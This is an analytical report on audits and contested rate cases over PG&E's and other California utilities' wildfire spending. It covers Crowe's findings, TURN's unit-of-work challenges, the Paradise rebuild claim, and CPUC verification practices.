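The figure of 60 comes from a guide by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which gives it as the minimum sample size for high assurance when the risk of serious noncompliance is higher. If 5% of a large set of orders contained errors, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 60 would be 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 4.6%. An auditor who found no errors could therefore be about 95% confident that the error rate was below 5%.

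That reasoning works only if the sample is entirely random. Because Crowe chose some orders to cover particular categories, its tests can show that a problem exists and how PG&E's accounting works, but they can't support an estimate of how much of the utility's wildfire spending was wrong. A purely random sample of orders would give the share of orders with errors, which could differ greatly from the share of dollars.

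Crowe published no error rate for the sample. Its eight findings include no missing invoices and no charges by PG&E for work that was never done. Crowe based its largest findings on comparisons of whole cost categories with the rate cases, so they depend little on the sample. Its list of 19 procedures includes no visits to work sites.

### What Crowe found at PG&E

| Finding | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
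| Overheads in wildfire accounts that existing rates already covered | $13.2 million | Questioned |
| Ordinary labor in wildfire accounts that existing rates already covered | $10.7 million | Questioned |
| Animal guards, poles and fuses too similar to work in the 2017 rate case | $35.9 million | Questioned |
| Capital spending above the imputed amounts, 2017–2020 | $799 million | Not yet claimed |
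| Vegetation management above the imputed amount, 2020 | $699 million | Not yet claimed |
| Tree-trimming costs pooled in large regional orders | No amount | Weak records |
| Cost categories in wildfire plans that do not match rate cases | No amount | Weak records |
| Inadequate procedures for recording time | No amount | Weak records |

The questioned costs come to $59.8 million. Crowe separately warned about nearly $1.5 billion that PG&E might claim later.

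Crowe's overall verdict on PG&E is less clear because its signed letter and summary table are inconsistent. In the letter, Crowe states that PG&E complied with its wildfire plans but failed the objectives on rate case funding and duplication. In the table, Crowe links every finding to duplication, the last four also to compliance with the plans, and none to rate case funding. Its verdicts on the other two utilities match that table, so the mistake may be in the letter. The individual findings are a better guide than the pass or fail marks.

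### Animal guards: most of the money, a quarter of the work

Utilities install guards in substations to keep birds and other animals from touching live equipment, which can cause outages and fires. In its 2017 rate case, PG&E forecast that it would do this work at 30 substations a year for three years at $70,000 each, for a total of $6.3 million. It recorded $5.32 million under that program from 2017 through 2020.

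PG&E spent 84% of the money, but Crowe could identify only 22 substations where it had done the work, at an average cost of about $241,000. The forecast implied 90 substations, so PG&E completed about 24% of the sites, even with an extra year. An audit comparing only dollars would have found just the $982,000 shortfall, which would have been far too small to require an explanation in PG&E's annual spending report.

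PG&E then recorded another $21.7 million of animal-guard work in a wildfire memorandum account for 2019 and the first nine months of 2020. In its claim for 2019, it reported upgrades at 19 sites and four urgent replacements, at an average cost of $411,000, nearly six times the original forecast (Crowe wrote "more than six times"). Crowe concluded that customers should not pay the $21.7 million as a separate wildfire cost.

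PG&E replied that the two programs differed in more than name. It said the original program covered substations outside high fire-threat areas and only certain types of equipment. The wildfire work, it said, was identified through a new program of enhanced inspections and included replacing insulators, batteries, breakers and combustible stairs. It said custom-made guards and a longer list of equipment had also raised the cost.

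This is a good reason not to compare $411,000 with $70,000 as if both were spent on the same thing, but it doesn't explain why PG&E reached only 22 sites under the original program. PG&E also did not show that its 2015 forecast had excluded substations in high fire-threat areas.

How much of the claim repeats what customers were already paying for depends on what they are considered to have bought:

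- If they bought a budget, PG&E had $0.98 million left to spend, and only that much of the new claim could duplicate it.
- If they bought work at 90 substations, PG&E still owed them 68, which would have cost $4.8 million at the forecast price.
- If they bought a working animal-guard program, whatever it cost, the whole $21.7 million is an overrun that PG&E should bear until its next rate case. This is closest to Crowe's position.

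If PG&E had lost the argument, it might not have lost the full amount, because it could still ask to recover the guards' remaining value as capital in a later rate case.

Crowe applied the same reasoning to $4.4 million of pole replacements and $9.9 million of fuses and line sensors. Its own tables show that from 2017 through 2019, PG&E had already spent $576 million on poles under its rate case, compared with an imputed $231 million, so it is hard to argue that rates still had room for another $4.4 million. In the rate case category that included fuses and sensors, however, PG&E spent only $89 million of an imputed $227 million. PG&E said it recorded the wildfire fuses in a different category and was replacing old ones with models that the state fire agency had certified as low-risk. Even so, Crowe had better grounds for questioning the fuses than the poles.

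### Overheads and ordinary labor

The dispute involved only $23.9 million in overheads and "straight time" labor, meaning regular hours without overtime. The overheads included vehicles, buildings, employee benefits and management. But the same issue arises whenever a utility moves existing staff to new safety work.

PG&E prepared its 2017 forecast in 2015, years before it had a wildfire plan. Crowe argued that PG&E might have reduced that forecast to allow for staff costs it expected to recover elsewhere, but could not have done so for wildfire programs that did not yet exist. Crowe concluded that existing rates already covered the employees and vehicles PG&E later used for wildfire work.

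PG&E answered that it forecasts activities rather than staff and decides later whether employees or contractors will do the work, so the rate case does not include any particular employee's salary. It argued that new work causes new labor and overhead costs, and that it was right to charge them to that work. PG&E also cited a review it had commissioned from Ernst & Young, which found that the company overspent its 2019 budget by about $600 million, even excluding the memorandum accounts. PG&E took this as proof that it had spent all the labor and overhead money in its rates.

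Whether it is reasonable to charge employees' wages to the wildfire account depends on what happened to their old work. In the earlier example of a line crew moved to fire-prevention work, customers would pay the same wages twice if the utility left the crew's routine work undone. But if the utility hired a contractor to do that work, its costs would have risen, and the charge would be reasonable.

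A company can exceed its total budget because poles cost more than expected and still leave routine repairs undone, so PG&E's overspending does not settle this. Crowe's tables also give some support to its position on overheads, which included questioning $2.7 million for "operating management and support". From 2017 through 2019, PG&E recorded $54 million for operational management and support under its rate case, compared with an imputed $137 million. The low recorded figure may partly reflect PG&E charging these costs to other accounts, since the amount for support in 2017 was negative. If the rates assumed that those costs would stay in the base budget, moving them to an account with separate recovery would be the problem Crowe was worried about.

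But Crowe inferred the double payment without tracing any employee's hours or showing that routine work had gone undone. It kept both findings and said that PG&E should at least provide a "quantifiable analysis" showing that rates had not already covered the costs. That was a fair demand of a company asking customers for more money.

### The $1.5 billion PG&E had not claimed

The $799 million of capital spending is mostly an ordinary overrun. PG&E exceeded the imputed amounts by $542 million from 2017 through 2019 and by $257 million in 2020. (Crowe's text gives PG&E's 2017–2019 spending as $5.326 billion, but only the $5.230 billion in its appendix is consistent with the $542 million.) PG&E had coded all of this spending to its rate cases, and Crowe was concerned that PG&E might later move some of it into a wildfire claim.

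PG&E said it would not. It gives each order a tag that links the cost to a single method of recovery. Starting with its 2020 rate case, it also used a method it called "fill the bucket." If it spent less than the imputed amount on an activity, it would subtract the unspent money from its wildfire claim for that activity. Crowe welcomed both assurances.

The subtraction is a sensible safeguard against paying twice, but it does not account for work left undone. For the original animal-guard program, it would have reduced PG&E's claim by less than $1 million, even though 68 substations still needed the work.

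Crowe found four different figures for the amount the Commission had adopted for PG&E's vegetation management in 2020: $548 million, $607 million, $867 million and $1.236 billion. PG&E's database recorded $1.247 billion in spending, so the company had exceeded the adopted amount by about $11 million to $699 million, depending on the figure used.

PG&E's explanation was convincing, and Crowe did not rebut it. The Commission had adopted $548 million. The $607 million was PG&E's request, the $867 million counted some costs twice, and the $1.236 billion was actual spending that PG&E had put under the wrong heading. But measured against the adopted amount, the overrun was the full $699 million.

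PG&E attributed the increase partly to a 2019 state law that raised tree workers' wages, which it said increased labor costs by 49%. Another cause was routine trimming left over from 2019, when crews paused it to meet their target for enhanced tree work. PG&E also switched from recording costs when it paid them to recording them when it incurred them, which can raise a year's total even if crews do no additional work.

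By then, the Commission had given PG&E a two-way account for vegetation management. PG&E could recover up to about $658 million through it (120% of the adopted amount), but had to justify anything above that in a separate application. About $590 million of the 2020 spending therefore still needed the Commission's approval.

### Categories that do not match, and time records

PG&E's rate cases sort costs into major work categories and list expense and capital separately, but its wildfire plans for 2020 and 2021 grouped costs into programs such as "system hardening" and combined expense with capital. As a result, the plans do not show which rate case categories covered the $335 million PG&E spent on hardening lines in 2019, or how much of that work the Commission had already funded.

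The state was partly responsible. Crowe noted that the Commission had never required the more detailed breakdown. PG&E said it had used "a variety of allocation methodologies and assumptions" to fit its programs into the state's template, which changed from year to year. Crowe recommended that PG&E report its wildfire costs using the rate case codes. Without common codes, the law against diverting money from an approved wildfire plan is also hard to enforce.

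Even with matching codes, a single job can belong to two programs. The California State Auditor's *Electricity and Natural Gas Rates* (2023) gives the example of utilities that increased the clearance between trees and power lines from 4 feet to 12 feet. Rates already covered trimming to 4 feet, so only the cutting beyond that was new. When a crew does both in one visit, either the crew must divide its time between two accounts or a manager must do so later by formula.

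That makes time records important, and Crowe found PG&E's procedures for them inadequate. In the previous year, PG&E employees had identified ten cases of fraud in time reporting. The company's policy did not explain in enough detail who should check that employees had charged their hours to the right account. Tree contractors used a separate system that PG&E had created to pay them faster, and PG&E had some difficulty retrieving supporting records from it.

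PG&E said supervisors reviewed employees' timesheets and several teams checked contractors' invoices, but it also planned an internal review of its procedures. Crowe did not identify any amount that had gone to the wrong account. Still, the finding weakens PG&E's argument that its order tags prevent double recovery, because a tag shows only which account an employee or contractor chose, and that choice can be wrong.

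Crowe also noticed that PG&E recorded some routine tree trimming in site-specific orders and much of the rest in large regional ones. Crowe warned that the same work could appear in both, but did not report finding any duplicates. PG&E acknowledged the risk and said it used site-specific orders only in special cases, such as when it had to shut off a line before trimming.

### Southern California Edison and San Diego Gas & Electric

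Crowe found a different pattern at the other two large utilities, which shifted money from approved work to wildfire work. According to the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety's *Performance Audit of Southern California Edison Wildfire Mitigation Plan Expenditures* (2021), Edison deferred $649.6 million of capital work and $50.8 million of operating work that the Commission had approved for 2018 through 2020. It recorded the wildfire work it did with that money in accounts for incremental costs. The office's *Performance Audit of San Diego Gas & Electric Wildfire Mitigation Plan Expenditures* (2021) describes a similar shift of $240 million in capital for 2019 and 2020.

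| | PG&E | Southern California Edison | San Diego Gas & Electric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years audited | 2017–2020 | 2018–2020 | 2019–2020 |
| Wildfire spending reported for 2019 | $1.09 billion | $1.47 billion | $264 million |
| Main variance from the rate case | $799 million of capital over | $700 million under | $240 million of capital under |
| Questioned costs | $59.8 million | None | None |

Deferring approved work creates a clearer risk of double payment than overspending does, so the last row doesn't show that only PG&E had a problem. Suppose customers are paying for $100 million of routine equipment. The utility postpones it, installs $100 million of insulated wire instead, and asks to recover the wire as an extra cost. If the Commission agrees and the utility never installs the routine equipment, customers pay for both projects but receive only the wire.

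Crowe recommended that each utility prove it had completed the deferred projects. If a utility had not, the Commission should refuse to let it recover the wildfire spending that the deferrals had funded. This is a better test than comparing dollars, because the utilities must show that they did the work. Both utilities also had the same mismatch of cost categories as PG&E.

Some of the deferrals had reasonable explanations. The Commission did not decide Edison's 2018 rate case until May 2019, about 17 months after the new rates were due to start, and it decided San Diego Gas & Electric's 2019 case that autumn. Both companies therefore had to plan much of their work before they knew the authorized amounts. Few people would have objected to their delaying routine equipment installation to protect lines in fire-prone areas first.

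The California State Auditor reported that San Diego Gas & Electric earned returns of 9.0% in 2019 and 9.1% in 2020, above its authorized 7.55%, so it may have profited from underspending. Edison earned 6.73% and 4.40% in those years, below its authorized 7.68%, despite deferring much more work. Returns depend on all of a company's costs, so they cannot show what happened to the deferred money. At the time of the audit, the Commission had not told utilities how to calculate their actual returns. It has since required them to do so every year by an agreed method, according to the California State Auditor's *Report 2022-115 All Recommendation Responses*.

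### The $2.5 billion figure

The State Auditor's 2023 report also notes that Crowe had questioned whether the three utilities should recover nearly $2.5 billion, because the costs either might duplicate amounts already in rates or needed more justification. The auditor had first reported this figure, the largest associated with these audits, in its 2022 report on wildfire oversight.

The amounts in Crowe's three audits add up to almost exactly that total, which is very likely how the auditor reached it.

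| | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| PG&E: questioned costs | 59.8 |
| PG&E: capital spending above the imputed amounts | 799 |
| PG&E: 2020 vegetation management above the imputed amount | 699 |
| Southern California Edison: deferred work | 700.4 |
| San Diego Gas & Electric: capital underspending | 240 |
| Total | 2,498 |

Crowe formally questioned only the costs in the first row, about 2% of the total. The total adds money PG&E spent above its authorized amounts to money the other two utilities did not spend on approved work. When Crowe finished, PG&E had not claimed the $799 million or the $699 million, and it said it would never claim the $799 million as a wildfire cost.

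The total also combines expenses with capital spending. At the ratio in the earlier example of missing pipe, San Diego Gas & Electric's $240 million would cost customers only about $25 million in the first year. The $2.5 billion is therefore spending that the Commission needed to check, not an amount that customers paid twice.

### What the Commission did about it

The Commission rejected Crowe's findings. It told the California State Auditor that Crowe had used a flawed method and that it had ultimately found no double recovery of the $2.5 billion. The utilities disputed many of the findings too, but Crowe generally stood by them.

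The Commission was right that Crowe had not proved double recovery, but the Commission's own assurance is also hard to evaluate because it relied heavily on the proceedings in which utilities apply to recover costs. In its 2022 report, the State Auditor had asked the Commission to go further by auditing wildfire costs that overlapped with earlier rate cases before approving them, and by requiring detailed analysis from any utility that claimed the costs Crowe had questioned.

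In March 2023, the Commission adopted procedures in response. It began keeping a list of proceedings in which utilities sought wildfire costs, and it studied its safeguards against paying twice. It considered the safeguards adequate if a review of an application showed that at least two of four audit criteria were met. The Commission also maintained that litigation over each claim already produced enough detailed analysis.

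The California Public Utilities Commission did begin to audit some claims itself. In June 2023, its audit branch completed an audit of Edison's application to recover wildfire and vegetation costs for 2021 (California Public Utilities Commission, 2023). According to the State Auditor, the branch found that Edison had overstated both the revenue it needed and its operating expenses for reducing fire risk, and had not substantiated part of its capital-related request. The commission later audited another Edison wildfire claim (California Public Utilities Commission, 2024). These audits came closer to what the State Auditor had recommended, and the 2023 results suggest that litigation alone would not have been a sufficient check.

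The State Auditor also found that the Commission did not regularly verify that utilities had completed the work for which they were claiming costs. The Commission's Energy Division said that verification was not its responsibility and that it relied on utilities to certify their evidence as correct. The Public Advocates Office analyzed whether costs were incremental but had no staff dedicated to checking work in the field.

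The State Auditor recommended that the Commission begin by February 2024 to verify a sample of the work in each claim, using site visits, photographs or satellite images. It also suggested using the annual compliance reports in which the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety already examines what each utility did under its wildfire plan. The Commission agreed to carry out most of the auditor's recommendations, and the others at least in part.

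## Contested claims for wildfire costs above the approved budget

When the State Auditor asked for more checks on wildfire costs, the Commission answered that litigation over each claim already provided enough detail. A utility that records such costs in a memorandum account must apply to recover them, and customer groups can contest the application. These groups have disputed far larger sums than the auditors did, mainly because they asked whether existing rates already covered the work, while the auditors mostly checked PG&E's records.

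### How a claim proceeds

The utility files an application with testimony explaining its costs, often supported by a review from an accounting firm it hired. The Commission may also order its own audit. Other parties send the utility written questions, called data requests, and then file testimony recommending that the Commission disallow some of the costs. After rebuttals and briefs, the Commission decides how much customers will pay, unless it approves a settlement between the parties.

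The utility has to prove that its costs are incremental and reasonable. In its May 2026 brief in one of these cases, PG&E described the standard as a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that its account must be more likely true than not. Challengers have to produce evidence that raises a reasonable doubt, but they don't have to prove the opposite. A decision is reasonable if managers used sound judgment given what they knew or should have known at the time, even if it wasn't the best one available.

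State approval of a wildfire plan does not settle either point. *Prepared Testimony of Thomas Long and Sylvie Ashford* (2024), given for The Utility Reform Network (TURN), a California customer group, cites a 2019 decision in which the Commission rejected PG&E's argument that work in "substantial compliance" with an approved plan must be reasonable. PG&E still asked the Commission in 2026 to take plan approval into account, since a utility can face penalties for failing to carry out its plan. The risk of penalties is a fair reason to accept that PG&E had to do the work, but it does not show whether PG&E paid too much for it.

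PG&E's claims grew very large after the wildfires of 2017 and 2018. In its 2020 rate case, the Commission authorized $4.66 billion of wildfire spending for 2020 through 2022, almost everything PG&E had requested. Long and Ashford calculate from the company's data that PG&E spent $11.7 billion. By August 2024, PG&E had asked to recover another $5.21 billion for those years, and the Commission had approved $519 million of it. The $4.66 billion probably understates what customers were already paying for, because it leaves out ordinary inspections and repairs in areas of high fire risk.

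PG&E also claimed $1.56 billion for 2019, and in February 2023 the Commission approved 81% of the revenue the utility had sought in that case. The $1.56 billion covers only costs in special accounts. PG&E had told Crowe that Ernst & Young found about $600 million of overspending in 2019 outside the memorandum accounts, which would bring the year's total to roughly $2.2 billion.

### What the auditors checked

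In June 2023, PG&E applied to recover wildfire costs from 2020 through 2022 (A.23-06-008). It had recorded more than $2.5 billion of these costs in two memorandum accounts, and it submitted a review by Ernst & Young with the application. According to Long and Ashford, the firm tested a small percentage of the costs to check whether PG&E had incurred them for activities the accounts allowed, recorded them accurately, and recorded them in only one account.

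Grant Thornton, another accounting firm, reviewed some of the same costs under the Commission's 2020 decision penalizing PG&E for the 2017 and 2018 wildfires. The firm tested for duplicate transactions and, in its June 2024 report, recommended disallowing costs that lacked sufficient records. It left the Commission to consider how much of the money a prudent utility would already have spent on routine fire prevention.

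TURN accepted both firms' adjustments but argued that neither review established that the costs were incremental. PG&E said Ernst & Young had assessed incrementality and found "no evidence of double recording", but the absence of double recording does not show that costs are incremental. In the earlier example of the line crew, an auditor looking for duplicates would find none, because the utility records the wages only in the wildfire account.

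The CPUC's *Cost Recovery Application 23-06-008 Gas Safety and Electric Modernization Expenditures Performance Audit* (2024) covers another part of the same application, with $238.1 million of recorded costs, nearly all from 2022. The Commission's auditors set out to check whether the costs were incremental, whether PG&E had documented them, and whether it had used the right accounts.

The largest finding was $4.0 million for first-time pipeline inspections that PG&E had recorded in an account that did not allow them. That account covers upgrades for in-line inspection beyond the 48 projects the Commission had already authorized, and the first inspections that follow those extra upgrades. A limit set by a number of projects is much easier to audit than one set by a phrase such as "wildfire mitigation".

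The auditors also questioned $468,789 that PG&E paid one vendor to keep equipment idle on site after another vendor's tool was damaged. PG&E disputed this finding. The auditors questioned another $40,032 in employee costs, including $900 for a canceled hotel stay. Together these three findings total $4.5 million, or 1.9% of the costs under audit. The auditors also found that PG&E had misstated part of an $820,341 revenue request because it assumed that equipment would enter service in June 2023, but the equipment entered service in October.

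| Reviewer | Working for | Costs under review | Main question | Amount challenged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ernst & Young | PG&E | Sample from $2.5 billion of wildfire costs | Did PG&E record the costs accurately and only once? | Minor adjustments |
| Commission auditors | The Commission | $238 million of gas and electric costs | Were the costs documented, allowable and incremental? | $4.5 million |
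| TURN | Customers | Selected programs within the $2.5 billion | Did PG&E do more work than rates covered, at a reasonable cost? | $1.38 billion |

Ernst & Young and the Commission's auditors both challenged only a small share of the money they reviewed, though the percentages are not directly comparable because they examined different accounts. Ernst & Young had an obvious reason to keep PG&E satisfied, since the utility hired it repeatedly, but the Commission's auditors had no such tie. The question a reviewer asked probably affected the findings more than who paid for the review.

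PG&E recorded $207.3 million for inspecting overhead distribution equipment. Ernst & Young's review led the company to remove about $2,000 of that, whereas TURN recommended disallowing $184.1 million.

### Counting work instead of dollars

TURN first had to find out how PG&E decided which costs were incremental, because the application did not explain it. Long and Ashford say this took several rounds of data requests. PG&E had generally assigned work to a wildfire account if it took place in or near an area of high fire threat, supported wildfire mitigation, and matched the description in its wildfire plan. PG&E did not check whether the 2020 rate case had already funded the work.

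This rule makes sense only if the rate case funded little work in high-risk areas. PG&E filed the case in December 2018, a month after the Camp Fire, and gave those areas priority in several of the programs it described. More than half its service territory is in an area of high fire threat or risk. The Commission is therefore very unlikely to have meant the inspection and repair budgets mainly for the rest of the territory.

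The answer also contradicted PG&E's assurance to Crowe that, starting with its 2020 rate case, it would "fill the bucket" before claiming more. Long and Ashford say PG&E considered that method in early 2020 but did not use it for the costs in this claim.

TURN proposed comparing units of work instead of dollars, so that work would count as incremental only if the utility completed more units than the rate case authorized. The table shows the result for three programs, with some figures calculated from totals in the testimony.

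| Program, 2020–2022 | Units authorized | Units completed | Units claimed as extra | Units above the authorized number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead patrols | 4,477,000 | 4,023,000 | 1,161,000 | None |
| Detailed overhead inspections | 1,471,000 | 2,135,000 | 1,219,000 | 664,000 |
| Overhead maintenance other than poles | 94,000 | 108,000 | 68,000 | 14,000 |

PG&E carried out fewer patrols than the rate case had funded but still claimed more than a million as extra work. Comparing dollars alone would have been enough to catch its $4.6 million claim for infrared inspections, because the Commission had authorized $6.7 million for them and PG&E spent only $5.7 million in total.

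PG&E defended its claim with a broader comparison, showing that total spending in its rate case accounts for all the programs it said it had expanded exceeded the total authorized. Long and Ashford answered with a simplified example of two programs, each authorized $10 for 10 units of work. The utility spends $5 to complete 5 units in one program and $25 to complete 10 units in the other. It spends $10 more than the authorized total without doing more than the authorized work in either program.

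This objection is sound, and PG&E's animal-guard work had shown the same problem.

### Who should pay for the higher cost per unit

Some detailed inspections still counted as additional under the unit test, but TURN challenged their cost as well. The rate case was based on about $28 per inspection, while those in the wildfire account averaged $128. Long and Ashford attribute the increase to PG&E rushing to make up for years of inadequate maintenance. Contractors went from less than a quarter of its inspectors to more than three-quarters, and their contracts barred them from combining patrols with detailed inspections.

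TURN therefore made two deductions from the $155.5 million PG&E had claimed for detailed inspections. It removed $70.7 million for inspections that rates already covered, then $66.4 million for the increased cost of the additional inspections. That left about $18.4 million, roughly what those inspections would have cost at $28 each.

The second deduction is harder to defend. PG&E said the new inspections had longer checklists and used digital records, so the $128 inspections may not be comparable to the $28 ones. TURN's deduction removes the entire increase, as if none of it came from better inspections, inflation or a shortage of qualified workers. Although PG&E was responsible for the backlog, it may not have been able to buy these inspections for $28 each even in a normal year.

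TURN had evidence that PG&E's inspections were of poor quality. When PG&E's quality-control team reviewed 7.4% of its distribution inspections in 2022, it found problems in 44% of those it reviewed. Most involved documents or photographs, but nearly a third affected maintenance notices, for example because the inspector had missed or mislabeled a serious defect. This undermines PG&E's claim that it had bought better inspections, but it doesn't show how much a good inspection should have cost.

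For programs without units, TURN had to use cruder methods. For some, it assumed that half the authorized money was for high-fire-threat areas because those areas cover about half of PG&E's territory. But the share of land is a poor guide to the share of equipment, and a worse guide to where PG&E most needed to work.

In total, TURN recommended disallowing $486.9 million of expense and $892.4 million of capital spending. These are the amounts it asked the Commission to refuse, not findings by the Commission. The capital total has two parts with very different consequences:

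- TURN considered $679.8 million unreasonable. It wanted the Commission to bar these costs from the rate base permanently, so that customers would never pay for them.
- It considered $212.6 million reasonable enough to remain eligible for the rate base, but not incremental. TURN asked for a $31 million cut in the revenue PG&E could collect through this claim.

Without that cut, PG&E had little reason to leave doubtful capital out of its claim. If it lost the argument about incremental capital, it could expect to be no worse off than if it had never made the claim.

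TURN and PG&E also disagreed about how to apply a penalty. The 2020 wildfire decision barred PG&E from recovering certain expenses, and $198 million of that penalty remained to be applied in this case. PG&E subtracted part of it from inspection costs that TURN said customers should not pay anyway. Subtracting the penalty from costs the Commission would have refused costs shareholders nothing extra. TURN wanted the Commission to decide which expenses were recoverable first and then subtract the penalty.

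### The 2021 tree work

PG&E's tree work in 2021 raised the question of cost control more directly. Borden (2023, *Prepared Testimony of Eric Borden*) testified for TURN that PG&E had spent 141% more than authorized on vegetation management that year. The figures below are in millions of dollars.

| | Authorized | Spent | Overspending | Open to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine tree work | 252 | 683 | 430 | 380 |
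| Enhanced tree work | 351 | 770 | 420 | 350 |
| Total | 603 | 1,453 | 850 | 730 |

The Commission could not review all of the overspending because it had agreed in advance to treat some of it as reasonable. Borden describes this allowance as 20% of the amount above the authorized budget, but in his figures it is $121 million, which is 20% of the budget itself and about 14% of the overspending. Such an allowance saves the Commission from litigating every ordinary overrun, but it also lets a utility exceed its budget by 20% without justifying the extra spending.

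PG&E gave several reasons for the cost of its enhanced tree work. A 2019 state law had raised tree workers' wages, crews had worked on 59,000 more trees than forecast, more of those trees had to be removed, and handling the cut wood cost more than expected. These reasons could explain much of the gap between PG&E's spending and a forecast it filed in 2018.

They are less convincing as an explanation of why PG&E exceeded its own budget. By the end of 2020, when the wage law was already in force, managers had approved $536 million to cover 1,800 miles. The forecasts they received still showed $536 million in November 2021. The forecast then rose to $664 million on December 7 and $781 million on December 23. PG&E finished the year at $770 million, $234 million over its internal budget. (Borden gives the difference as $245 million.)

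PG&E reported completing 1,983 miles that year, 10% more than it had budgeted for, and the average cost per mile was about 30% higher. Its spending per tree also rose, from about $1,730 over the first nine months to $2,890 in the last three. Removing a tree costs more than pruning it, and some bills may have arrived late, so the increase does not prove waste. But managers should have had a better idea of the cost before the work was nearly finished.

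Borden recommended that customers pay none of the $350 million of enhanced tree work open to review. He argued that PG&E had not shown that the extra spending reduced wildfire risk, and that fires started by vegetation in high-threat areas rose 47% from 2018 to 2021 after adjusting for weather. The adjustment is weak because it divides the number of fires by a measure of how many miles of line were under fire-weather warnings and for how long. A year with few warnings can therefore look worse even if the number of fires stays the same.

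His criticism of PG&E's budgeting is stronger because it relies on what managers knew at the time, which is the basis of the reasonableness test. It concerns the same year of work that helped PG&E leave the Commission's enhanced oversight process, but crews can work in the right places and still cost too much.

Borden also asked the Commission to make any recovery for routine tree work subject to refund. State investigators had found that the tree that started the 2021 Dixie Fire, which burned nearly a million acres, had damage and decay that inspectors could have noticed from the ground. A refund condition would have let the Commission approve the costs and still return money to customers if it later penalized PG&E for its tree work.

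### The claim for rebuilding Paradise

In November 2024, PG&E filed another application (A.24-11-009), mainly to recover the cost of rebuilding its system around the town of Paradise after the Camp Fire. It requested $435.0 million in revenue. The rebuilding accounted for $363.5 million of the costs, after PG&E deducted insurance payments, more than $700 million in earlier disallowances, and other offsets. According to a presentation attached to the *Pacific Gas and Electric Company Notice of Ex Parte Communication* (2026), PG&E had buried 203.7 miles of main electric line, which it estimated cut the risk of the lines starting fires by 98%.

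TURN wanted the Commission to refuse the whole rebuilding request until it had reviewed how PG&E ran its system before the fire. PG&E replied that the 2020 decision had already done this and imposed more than $2 billion in penalties and other remedies. It also argued that much of the new construction went beyond restoring service. If the 2020 settlement resolved all the financial consequences of causing the fire, PG&E has the better argument, because a further disallowance would penalize it twice for the same conduct.

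The Public Advocates Office recommended disallowing $344.3 million across the application, mostly for regular wages and overheads. It argued that existing rates already paid for PG&E's workforce, as Crowe had argued about a much smaller sum. PG&E again answered that rates pay for activities rather than employees.

PG&E's claim gained support from its 2023 rate case, in which the Commission refused its request to include regular wages for catastrophe response in base rates. PG&E says the decision noted that the company's forecasts were based on activities. If customers do not pay those wages through base rates, it would be unfair to refuse them here on the ground that base rates cover them.

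This resolves only part of the objection, because customers could still pay twice if crews responding to a storm left their routine repairs undone. The Commission would need to know what happened to that work.

PG&E again relied on Ernst & Young, which analyzed $1.723 billion of costs for this application. The firm concluded that the catastrophe costs were incremental, and PG&E removed $2.7 million from the rebuilding claim in response to its findings. After reviewing $12.1 billion of costs over several years, the firm also reported no evidence that any cost was recorded in more than one account. As in the earlier case, that result does not show whether PG&E had completed the work its base rates funded.

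The Commission has given such reviews more weight than TURN thinks they deserve. PG&E quotes a September 2025 decision (D.25-09-008) in which the Commission accepted an independent audit as verification that costs in PG&E's wildfire balancing account were incremental. If the Commission takes the same approach to the Paradise claim, the Public Advocates Office will need more than its general argument that rates already cover the workforce to challenge the costs successfully.

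Both sides had finished their briefs by June 3, 2026. On July 20, PG&E's representatives met with one commissioner's advisers and were still asking for approval.

### Repeat findings in 2026

The Commission's auditors also review accounts outside these contested claims. In the CPUC's *Balancing Accounts Performance Audit* (2026), published in June, they examined PG&E's balancing accounts for 2024. They tested $167 million of transactions, 13% of the expenses recorded in the 14 accounts they sampled, and made four findings:

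- PG&E understated the total that customers owed across its balancing accounts by $3.3 million.
- It overstated interest by $893,476.
- It could not provide the contract rates to support $394,660 of payments, mostly for vegetation management.
- It paid a contractor $2,200 twice.

PG&E did not dispute any of these findings. The amounts are small, but the auditors had reported all four problems in April 2024, and PG&E later said it had corrected them. The auditors concluded that its new procedures had not worked, but that five other problems from the 2024 report no longer needed attention.

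The auditors also checked some of the work itself, which is rare in the reviews of PG&E's spending. They used online images and site visits to check 26 locations where contractors had reported trimming trees and five apartment buildings where PG&E had paid for solar panels. The State Auditor had recommended this kind of verification in 2023. The sample was too small to show how often PG&E pays for work that contractors have not done, but it gave the auditors evidence from outside the company's own records.

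### What the challengers found, and how long it took

By asking how PG&E made decisions, TURN found problems that the accounting reviews were not designed to find and that even perfect invoices would not have shown. It learned that PG&E had claimed work without checking whether rates already covered it, and that managers had expected to stay within their 2021 tree budget until almost the end of the year.

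The auditors also found errors that TURN would probably have missed, such as the charge for idle equipment. TURN lacked the resources to examine all of PG&E's wildfire claim, which covered more than 150 activities. It also relied on unit counts that PG&E supplied, even though a court-appointed monitor had found serious gaps in the company's inspection records. If PG&E had reported work it never did, TURN would have counted that work.

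Contested cases take a long time to decide. The Commission took about 29 months to decide PG&E's claim for 2019. It took about 26 months to decide an application from December 2023, which it approved only in part, according to the CPUC's *Decision Granting, in Part, Request by Pacific Gas and Electric Company* (2026). The Paradise claim had been open for 20 months by July 2026, and some of its costs dated from 2018.

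Most of the delay comes from exchanging evidence and arguing over what it means, rather than from the Commission's audits. The auditors finished the gas and electric audit about eight months after a commissioner announced it, while the rest of the case was still under way. Through the exchange of evidence and argument, TURN also learned how PG&E had sorted its costs.

The delay matters because PG&E has already spent the money. The Commission can only decide who pays, often years after crews have finished, whereas in a rate case it can refuse to fund a program before the utility starts it. A late decision also gives managers little guidance, since they may have repeated the same practice for several more years before the Commission rules on it.

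Senate Bill 254 could reduce the number of these disputes by limiting wildfire memorandum accounts to costs that are unforeseen as well as incremental. About three-quarters of the $2.5 billion in PG&E's 2023 application was for "Increased Work", its term for activities already in its rate case that it said it had expanded or accelerated. PG&E would find it hard to call those activities unforeseen, but it could still argue that it had not foreseen how much work they would require. The Commission would then again need to compare the work that rates had funded with the work PG&E did.

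## What regulators order when safety money is not spent as approved

Contested claims begin when a utility asks customers for more money. A commission can act earlier. When it approves safety money, it can state what will happen if the utility spends it on something else. For PG&E's pipe replacement program, the Commission at first only expressed a hope about how the money would be spent, but later set a condition. After the San Bruno explosion, it made shareholders pay for pipeline work.

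### A hope, in 1992

In 1986, a Commission report found that PG&E had left unspent about $10 million of the more than $65 million authorized for pipeline leak repairs from 1980 through 1984, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1986). Regulators urged PG&E to speed up its plan to replace old pipe and warned of "probable disastrous gas incidents".

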